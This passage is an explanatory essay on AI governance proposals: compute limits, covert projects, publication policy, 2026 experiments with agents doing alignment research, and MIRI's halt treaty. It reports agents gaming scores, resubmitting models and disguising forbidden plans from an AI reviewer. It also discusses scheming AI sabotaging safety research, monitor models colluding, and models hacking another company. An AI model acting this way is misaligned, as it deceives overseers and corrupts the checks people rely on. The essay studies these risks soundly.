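In the LessWrong discussion that the AI Futures Project started about the scenario, one participant preferred the reverse, called "Plan A*". Governments would keep most of the deal's other parts but heavily restrict the supply of compute. Algorithmic progress would continue, but the shortage of chips would slow it. The participant guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that it was among about five plans that could compete with the one in the scenario.

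The guess came without a calculation, but the frozen-compute example allows a rough check. Thirty years of research on a fixed stock of chips would make methods about 39 times as efficient. In the early 2020s, methods became 3.5 times as efficient each year and training compute grew fourfold, for a combined gain of 14-fold a year. Thirty years under the freeze would therefore bring less progress than a year and a half at those rates. By this measure the guess looks cautious. But Barnett's catalogue and the possibility that AI labour replaces experiments both suggest that the freeze would slow progress less than this. If methods kept improving threefold a year despite the compute shortage, a 39-fold gain would take little more than three years.

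Plan A* is easier to enforce. Another commenter despaired of governing algorithms. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and academics suspect that the data also made the AI smarter. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, opens talks with its Indian counterpart. Before the talks produce a result, companies in Europe and America copy the technique, and signs later emerge that it makes AI systems more likely to scheme. The commenter doubted that this kind of oversight could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and trusted governments much more to control physical objects such as chips and factories.

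Restricting compute also keeps the hardware overhang small, so a single algorithmic breakthrough would cause a smaller jump in capabilities. But scarce compute makes hidden chips more valuable. One reply in the discussion pointed out that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage while everyone else had enormous data centres, but might gain a lot if the world had given up most of its chips and was still arguing ten years later about how to restart. The commenter who favoured physical controls thought such a project would probably be discovered. They also believed that most AI chips wear out after about five years, which would hurt a project that couldn't buy replacements.

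### How long before a covert project catches up

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a covert project holds 1.5% of the world's compute, or 1/67 of the total. Once methods are 67 times as efficient, the project can do what the entire stock could do when the deal began. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, this takes

ln(67) ÷ ln(g) years

At threefold a year, it takes about 3.8 years. At 1.5-fold, it takes about 10.4.

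The same formula works for smaller holdings. One branch of the *AI 2040* scenario has a covert project with 500,000 H100 equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The last row of the table shows a university cluster with 200 H100 equivalents.

| Hidden compute | Gain in efficiency needed | Years at threefold a year | Years at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the total | 67 times | 3.8 | 10.4 |
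| 500,000 chips out of 200 million | 400 times | 5.5 | 14.8 |
| 200 chips out of 200 million | 1 million times | 12.6 | 34 |

Slowing algorithmic progress helps more than improving inspections. If algorithms improve threefold a year, cutting the share of hidden chips from 1.5% to 0.25% gains less than two years. Slowing that improvement to 1.5-fold a year gains more than six years, even if inspectors find no more chips. It also delays the point at which a university cluster can train a dangerous system. After that point, according to Astral Codex Ten, a deal that doesn't rely on trust is impossible.

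The table exaggerates the danger in some ways. It assumes that the project gets every new method at once and that the methods work as well on its small stock as on a large one, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt. A project that matched the whole world's starting position would also still have to build superintelligence. But a project that stole a finished model could skip much of the work.

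Letting legal compute grow doesn't change these dates, but it does change what the covert project would face. If the world's stock grew fivefold a year for three years, as it does in the scenario, a hidden 1.5% share would shrink to about 0.01%. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040* holds that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Much stronger legal AI might also help to find the project or defend against it. Growing compute therefore helps if the danger comes from falling behind a rival, but much less if any uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe, however small the project that built it.

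### Whether to publish the research

*AI 2040* would have companies publish nearly all their methods, which seems to give a covert project the methods it needs. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* is sympathetic to the idea but stresses how radical it is, since even members of the public could run the same experiments as AI researchers.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought this could be fatal. Researchers who are free to communicate might find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and regulating giant data centres would then no longer protect anyone. The commenter wanted legal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, like those governments already have for military radar and nuclear weapons, with access limited to researchers with security clearance. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present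 in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that China would not see the restrictions as an attempt to get ahead. The commenter accepted that this would slow research drastically and considered the slowdown most of the benefit.

Someone replied on behalf of the scenario's team that restricting speech is generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. The same person was open to a stricter version of the plan if there were enough political will and a way to limit the harm. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because they thought an informed public would mainly be useful for demanding that the research stop.

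Another reply raised a harder problem, which is that keeping an extremely efficient method from the public would not stop the Chinese and American governments from using it. If each country had observers in the other's laboratories, both governments would learn about the method as soon as anyone found it, and they are the two parties best able to run it in secret. The deal would therefore survive only if both were too frightened of the technology to use it. The commenter conceded that extinction would probably follow within three years even if only the two governments had the method, but saw secrecy as a way to delay it and leave more time for something unexpected to help.

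The AI Futures Project favors openness partly because, in the supplement *ai 2040 transparency plan*, it judges bad regulation to be a greater danger than covert projects. If research is secret, the only experts who can advise a regulator on the latest systems work for the companies it regulates. Publication also weakens the incentive to look for new methods, because a company that must share a discovery immediately can't use it to stay ahead. Critics answered that being first still has value, and that the chance to publish attracts researchers. One critic reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, had accepted much of this on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

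Secrecy does make it harder for small projects to keep up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up with the frontier, accounts for this but finds that they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. The supplement gives very rough guesses of how much progress would leak under different rules. Applying these guesses to the covert project with 1.5% of the world's compute gives the illustrative times below, if the project does no research of its own and leaks pass on the stated share of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

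| Rule | Share that leaks | Years at threefold a year | Years at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly everything | 67% | 5.7 | 15.5 |
| Researchers work in secure sites but can go home, and auditors release edited reports | 47% | 8.1 | 22 |
| Researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with the outside | 14% | 27 | 74 |

Moderate secrecy adds less than two and a half years if methods improve threefold a year. Full publication would be better if it helped governments slow that improvement to 1.5-fold a year, because the project would then need 15.5 years instead of 8.1. Near-total secrecy would be better still, but the AI Futures Project considers it extremely difficult to achieve, and outsiders could not check the safety cases for what the researchers built.

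## Experiments with AI systems that do alignment research

Limits on compute and algorithms only provide time, and a controlled takeoff depends on AI systems using much of that time for alignment research. The takeoff will achieve far less if AI becomes too dangerous to run before it can do this research well. In 2026 experiments on alignment research, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) did well when a computer could score their results, but badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

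### How each generation is meant to help align the next

In July 2023, OpenAI turned this idea into a research programme called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a large scale, and use it to align superintelligence. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured as of July 2023. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote the paper on one of the 2026 experiments.

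In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the plan in order to criticise it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In their version, researchers first build an agent, Agent 0, that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that it isn't scheming. Agent 0 and its human colleagues then work out how to align the slightly more capable Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the work on Agent 2.

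Humans do less of the research at each step. At first they choose the goals and interpret the experiments. Later, AI systems propose research directions and write safety cases, and humans act more like a funding body reviewing its grantees' work.

The plan works only if each step is small enough for the current agent to manage and the early judgements are right, because a misaligned Agent 1 would help to judge Agent 2. If each judgement had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten judgements in a ten-step plan would be right about 82% of the time. Going slowly lets developers take smaller steps, but smaller steps require more judgements. With twenty steps, each judgement would need a 99% chance of being right to keep the same odds.

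### Ten faults that a computer can score

The first experiments of 2026 were fairly narrow. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that retrains language models to remove faults such as political bias. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model the new method closed. A secondhand summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, gives scores of 97% for the agents and 23% for human researchers.

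*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a much broader test, run through an Anthropic research programme. The researchers gave agents ten faults to fix in small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer because the user disagrees, and deception, in which a model under pressure states something it has privately shown it knows to be false. Others included power seeking, leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

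For each fault, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent would choose a method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model. The agents could read and build on each other's results, but the rules barred them from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions.

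The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so that an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

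For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and found improvements for almost every fault. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement didn't carry over when agents worked against only one test, so the result depended on people choosing several good tests.

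### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The team turned every idea into code and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the human methods on all seven faults. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

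The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. The agents could revise their ideas after seeing them fail, and they needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The agents also had very little to beat on three of the seven faults, where no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

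Luck also helped the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts and the scoring was noisy. If the noise had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods would score about five points too high. An error of that size is far too small to explain the result on deception, but it could matter where the scores were close.

The agents are much cheaper than a human researcher. At about $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200.

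Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need help choosing a method, though they still relied on people to decide which faults mattered and how to measure them.

Most of the methods were conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on better answers it had written itself, an approach based on earlier research. When the team made the agents look for a more original method, the result did much better in the Petri audits for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

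A smaller experiment came closer to the sequence a controlled takeoff needs, in which each AI helps align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

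The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so this time Petri couldn't serve as an independent check. The early version had also received some alignment training already. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the long training on other tasks that a frontier model goes through.

The team published the first version in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", describes the evidence better.

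### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents do research without a numerical score to improve. They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so agents couldn't find the answers online. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra money for chips. The original authors then reviewed what the agent had written.

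One question, close to alignment research, was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it has seen before. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged their equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

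AI reviewers assigned to criticise the drafts raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result. Twelve of the study's co-authors had estimated in advance the chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

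The agents may improve quickly. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. But agents in that benchmark start with the original code and data, so it measures much the same engineering skill that Kirgis and colleagues later found to be strong. It doesn't measure judgement, which they found lacking.

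### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of research automation in September 2026. Each company collected its own figures and has a commercial interest in how capable its models look.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human time. This ratio measures how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Planning was a tiny part of what the agents did.

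Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the figures on internal records, including messages on Slack.

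Neither company published an equivalent figure for alignment research alone. This kind of evidence also warrants caution. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that its staff survey was little help in judging the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised the report for neglecting the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

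### Work that experiments can test

The gap between the two main experiments fits the distinction between empirical and conceptual alignment research, which Carlsmith considers central in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Empirical research addresses questions that an experiment can help answer, such as whether a new method makes a model lie less. Conceptual research relies much more on argument. For example, researchers can't safely test whether a method that works on systems too weak to escape human control would still work on one that could escape.

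Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual research, because people can judge empirical results roughly as they do in other sciences. He also thinks it could make automating the conceptual research safer. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on how to catch errors in AI-written arguments, how to detect scheming, and how behaviour learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. If those experiments went well, people would have better reasons to trust AI with questions that experiments can't settle.

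The 2026 evidence supports the first half of this plan. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can do some empirical work cheaply and at scale, although they tested the part with the clearest scores. Kirgis and colleagues also gave agents empirical questions, but the agents failed because they had to choose the experiments and interpret the results. An agreement that waited for AI to become good at conceptual work might therefore first have to wait for AI to show better judgement in empirical work.

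### Sabotage

A scheming AI system could use its research to protect itself or its successors. It might design a test for deception with a gap that only it knew about, or deliberately do poor work on the questions that threatened it most. If Agent 0 were scheming, every later safety case could rest on work it had corrupted.

Chen and colleagues looked through 1,601 attempts and found cheating, none of it very serious, in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 attempts, an agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, and in one of these it reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent copied the format of a test, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. A few attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating.

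These agents cheated to get higher scores, a motive much easier to detect than a hidden goal. They didn't try very hard to avoid being caught, and the 2.4% includes only those that were caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating. This works when the cheating is careless, but a scheming model might recognise another copy's plan and let it pass.

Independent checks make sabotage harder in empirical work, because a second team using a different model can repeat an experiment and compare the results. Sabotage would be easier in philosophical work, where nobody can check an argument by rerunning it.

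### Sincere work with hidden mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tried to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that lack a clear standard and on which people tend to make systematic mistakes. AI systems trained on those judgements would learn the same mistakes. Training also rewards whatever convinces human reviewers, so the errors that remain would be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

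Some of the mistakes would also be unfamiliar to reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the file name may realise it is being tested and behave well. Few human researchers would make that mistake, so few reviewers would think to look for it.

Scientists in other fields recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 helped change their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because if they wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, the first clear evidence of their mistake could be a catastrophe.

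Even sound studies can mislead people who combine them badly. If five tests would each miss a scheming system 20% of the time, and their misses were independent, all five would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes them all useless, the chance of missing the schemer rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high, and running more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it. AI-written research is especially vulnerable to such shared errors because the agents may have the same training data, methods and even weights.

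Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to tasks they can't. The other is scalable oversight, or helping people judge work that is too hard for them to judge unaided, for example by breaking it into smaller parts or having two AI systems debate it. They think neither has yet solved the problem of combining evidence that shares the same weaknesses.

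*Preparing for Automated Alignment* also warns that the handover from human researchers to AI might go well at first and make people complacent, so that they check less carefully just as the mistakes become more serious. The experiment on ten faults could encourage this complacency, because people can easily mistake success on measurable problems for progress on the ones nobody can measure.

### Capabilities research that speeds up more than safety research

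The third danger is that AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, even if all the research it produces is good. Companies can measure capability with benchmarks, sales and the speed of a training run, so agents working on it get clear feedback. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If it is mostly improving scores, agents that fail at original research could still drive a very fast takeoff.

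Suppose the next step in capability would take 30 months without AI, giving safety researchers 30 months to prepare. If AI makes capabilities research 30 times as fast and safety research ten times as fast, the step takes one month, and safety researchers do ten months' worth of work in that time. Each generation would then arrive with a third of the preparation it would have had without AI, even though safety research is moving faster than ever. Developers could restore the original balance by taking three months over the step.

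Chen and colleagues expect a version of this problem. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each trial took only half an hour. In more capable systems, the failures that matter may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Alignment would then improve more slowly, while work on capabilities would still get quick feedback.

Companies can also choose to put more resources into safety. Raj reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research compute to safety. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. The higher share is mildly encouraging, although some valuable safety research needs very little compute. A controlled takeoff would let companies raise the share of compute they devote to safety without worrying that a rival would overtake them.

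### Whether useful AI arrives before dangerous AI

Sceptics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that the plan can be started safely. AI that is weak enough to trust can help with experiments and code, but they don't think it can solve the central problem of keeping something much smarter than humans aligned. In their view, a system able to solve that problem would need a deep understanding of minds, goals and deception, which would also make it good at manipulating the people who relied on it. Those people would therefore have to align the system before they could trust its help with alignment.

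Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Ghaffary recalls in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in July, OpenAI's models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That summer, agents still couldn't write a publishable paper on an open question. Dangerous hacking skill came before good research judgement. If that order holds in other areas, developers will have to manage dangerous systems for some time before those systems can help with the hardest alignment problems.

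Carlsmith replies that the first automated researchers would need to do alignment research about as well as the best humans, not align a superintelligence themselves, and that building a trustworthy system at that level may be much easier. Each generation would then only have to help align the next. How dangerous a system is also depends on what it can access and how closely people watch it, so a government that kept top-expert AI under tight restrictions could get more useful research from it than a company that rushed to release it.

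The sceptics can answer that a human-level researcher running as a million fast copies is no longer much like a human, and ask how anyone would know that its solution was right. The disagreement depends largely on whether the hard problem can be broken into steps that people can check. If it can, even modest AI systems could make steady progress on it. But years of careful empirical work might make almost no progress if the problem needs one deep insight that nobody can test in advance.

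So far the evidence shows that AI can do useful alignment research on problems with clear scores before it becomes superintelligent. It doesn't yet show this for the problems sceptics care about most.

### How human checking limits the gain

Suppose AI gets over all these difficulties but people still have to check its work. Let *h* be the share of the original work that humans must do at their own speed, and let *s* be the speed-up on everything else. The overall speed-up is

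1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

If humans must do 10% of the work and AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, research as a whole goes only about nine times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Work that humans must still do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
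| 3.3% | 7.7 times | 23 times | 30 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The earlier example assumed that top-expert AI would make research thirty times as fast. Even if AI did the rest of the work instantly, that gain would require human checking to take up less than 3.3% of the original work. If AI did the rest a hundred times as fast as humans, the limit would be about 2.4%.

Human review of code became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Checking research takes even longer. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts to spend days on each review of papers that agents had written in six days.

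A developer could reduce the human share by letting AI systems check one another. Anthropic's automated monitoring already flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people see about 50 of them. But checks by similar systems bring back the problem of shared mistakes. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study, for instance, buried their most important criticisms among many minor ones. They were right to reject both papers, but nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good paper.

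Some kinds of research need much less human checking. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so people would mainly have to confirm that the theorem describes the kind of safety they want. Most current alignment research can't be checked this way. Hiring more reviewers helps when they can divide up the work, but somebody still has to consider all the evidence together and decide whether the next system is safe.

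This is why alignment research would still take time even with AI labour. Suppose a project would take human researchers 1,000 days, including 100 days of checking. AI that is a hundred times as fast would do the other 900 days of work in nine, but the checking would still take 100, for a total of 109 days. If AI became ten times faster again, the project would still take almost 101 days. A company with a six-month lead could complete one such project and part of a second. In ten years, researchers could complete 33 in a row, each building on what people learned from the last.

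Experiments impose a similar limit. If the important failures appear only after an agent has worked continuously for ten days, researchers who need each result before designing the next trial can run about 36 trials a year. More chips would let them run different trials in parallel, but faster thinking wouldn't shorten any single trial.

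## The MIRI treaty: stopping instead of slowing

Researchers at MIRI think it is too dangerous to keep building stronger AI in the hope that it will help with alignment. In November 2025 they proposed instead that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress in general AI, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing systems (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

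Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Governments could sign the treaty without believing this. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries already guard against far smaller risks.

An earlier MIRI draft, called a treaty, gave most of the inspection work to a central international authority. In the 2025 version, an international body helps with coordination, but the United States and China do most of the checking themselves. They also form the executive council that runs the agreement, which other powerful countries could join later.

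### Limits on training and chips

The training limits count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Some companies had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would let people keep running both models but ban training new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The parties could change the limit later.

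Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that developers increasingly use for training. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would reach the training limits of 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same chips about a thousand years.

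One reader therefore thought the chip limit was too strict and suggested about 64 chips instead. But if methods keep improving, a limit that looks strict at first becomes looser every year.

The coalition would look for chips much as in *AI 2040*. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The inspectors would need to be on site at first, though tamper-resistant features built into the chips might eventually allow freer use with fewer visits.

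### A ban on some research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as those from the largest runs of 2025. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and don't think it would be right.

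A sudden breakthrough might come without the warning that steady progress would give, and a new kind of AI that needed far less compute could fall outside the limits altogether. Peter Barnett, a co-author, had already concluded from his catalogue of innovations that limits on compute alone wouldn't slow such progress much.

So the coalition would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the inspections easier to defeat. It would exempt specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

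This is the least finished part of the proposal. When a reader asked how the ban would work in detail, a member of the team replied that they didn't have good answers yet. The ban's wording matters a great deal for alignment because researchers often learn about a model's faults by training it in new ways. A broad ban would stop some of that work, while a narrow one would let companies present capabilities research as safety research.

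### Enforcement, costs and the way out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. It would respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could act directly to disrupt the offending project.

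Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Industry and investors would lose money. Governments would also gain powers over data centres and researchers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues consider this danger smaller than the current danger that perhaps ten people or fewer could end up controlling a superintelligence.

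MIRI suggests several conditions for resuming development. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

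Scher and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is politically possible yet. They propose starting with transparency and other measures that build trust. In a version for a 2026 conference, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The statement shows that some people support the idea, but signing it is much easier than giving up an industry.

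### Why MIRI wants to stop early

A halt is easier to enforce before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a finished model can cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research itself, limits on training are no longer enough. Inspectors also have to control how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive. The agreement is designed to stop progress before AI reaches that point.

A version of the treaty signed today would probably need some of the controls on existing models that Scher and colleagues still hoped to avoid in November 2025. Claude now leads some of Anthropic's AI research, and OpenAI's models have hacked another company.

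They don't rule out that automated alignment research could work if companies were much more careful, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. One critic thought the paper blurred the claim that the world needs to stop for decades with the claim that it *might* need to, and accepted only the second. The agreement's text is compatible with either claim, since it would allow a long halt without requiring one.

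### Is a controlled takeoff any easier to get?

People often dismiss a shutdown as politically impossible but support a controlled takeoff. A 2025 LessWrong post comparing the two plans gives five reasons to doubt that this is consistent.

Gathering and monitoring the world's AI chips would be a huge political step under either plan. Governments that had taken it would be far more worried about AI than they are today, so a complete ban might no longer seem extreme to them.

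The comparison also has to be with a controlled takeoff as it would work in practice. Officials who knew little about AI might run it and use the agreement to hand out favours. The post's author accepts that even a badly run agreement might gain time by slowing everyone down, but thinks its supporters should then say this is all they expect from it.

A ban on large training runs is also simpler to agree on and police than a slowdown. Stopping is an obvious rule for rivals to settle on, while going slowly and carefully would require them to negotiate what "careful" means. A ban that also covers research loses some of this advantage, because officials would have to decide which safety research to allow.

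The fourth point is that competitive pressure can bias the judgement of the people doing the work. Suppose a company's next model may be dangerous, the evidence is unclear, and a competitor is about to release a new product. The company's researchers would find it very convenient to conclude that their safeguards were good enough. A shutdown would remove that pressure, but so would a controlled takeoff in which a trusted outside body decided on each training run. The post acknowledges that people sympathetic to MIRI have biases too, though they aren't the ones building the systems.

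Finally, what is politically possible will change with more alarming demonstrations of AI's abilities. The most effective ones would make leaders in several countries feel personally threatened. The post calls for a draft agreement to be ready by then, so that governments have something to adopt.

These are good arguments against assuming that a controlled takeoff is the easy option, but weaker evidence that governments would accept a shutdown. One commenter pointed out that most political leaders are over 50 and might expect to die of old age without superintelligence. The commenter feared that if experts put the risk of catastrophe at around 20%, some leaders would privately take the gamble, and government projects would continue even after a ban on private ones.

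Others replied that most people would be horrified by even a 5% chance of destroying the world, and that people care about their own children without needing an elaborate theory about future generations. Leaders may also not believe that AI could greatly extend their lives. But a leader who took superintelligence seriously enough to ban it might well believe in its benefits too.

### What the two sides dispute

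In a discussion of the MIRI paper, the LessWrong post's author and a defender of Plan A went through their disagreements one by one. Some turned out to matter much less than expected. For instance, the defender thought a superintelligence under Chinese control would be worse than one under democratic control, but was willing to make concessions to China if doing so made alignment more likely to succeed.

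The defender worried mainly about how long any agreement would last. The defender had taken part in several war games, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and the agreement often broke down. The post's author agreed that a lot could go wrong in 30 years and thought this was a reasonable argument against a long shutdown. But war games are weak evidence of how often real agreements fail, because the players have much less to lose than governments would.

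They disagreed more about what AI can contribute in the meantime. The defender thought it plausible, but was not confident, that people could get essential safety research out of very strong but still controllable systems. If that failed, developers could stop and try something else, such as making humans more intelligent. Sceptics expect that any AI able to do the hardest research would already be too dangerous to trust. One added that the skills AI is gaining are not the ones alignment research lacks.

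Defenders of Plan A also complain that the MIRI agreement has no plan for resuming development. The post's author replied that the agreement sets up a body that can change the rules once researchers produce credible safety cases, and that specifying much more now would be pointless. One defender answered that once this body began approving new systems, the world would be back in something like Plan A, but with less safety research done.

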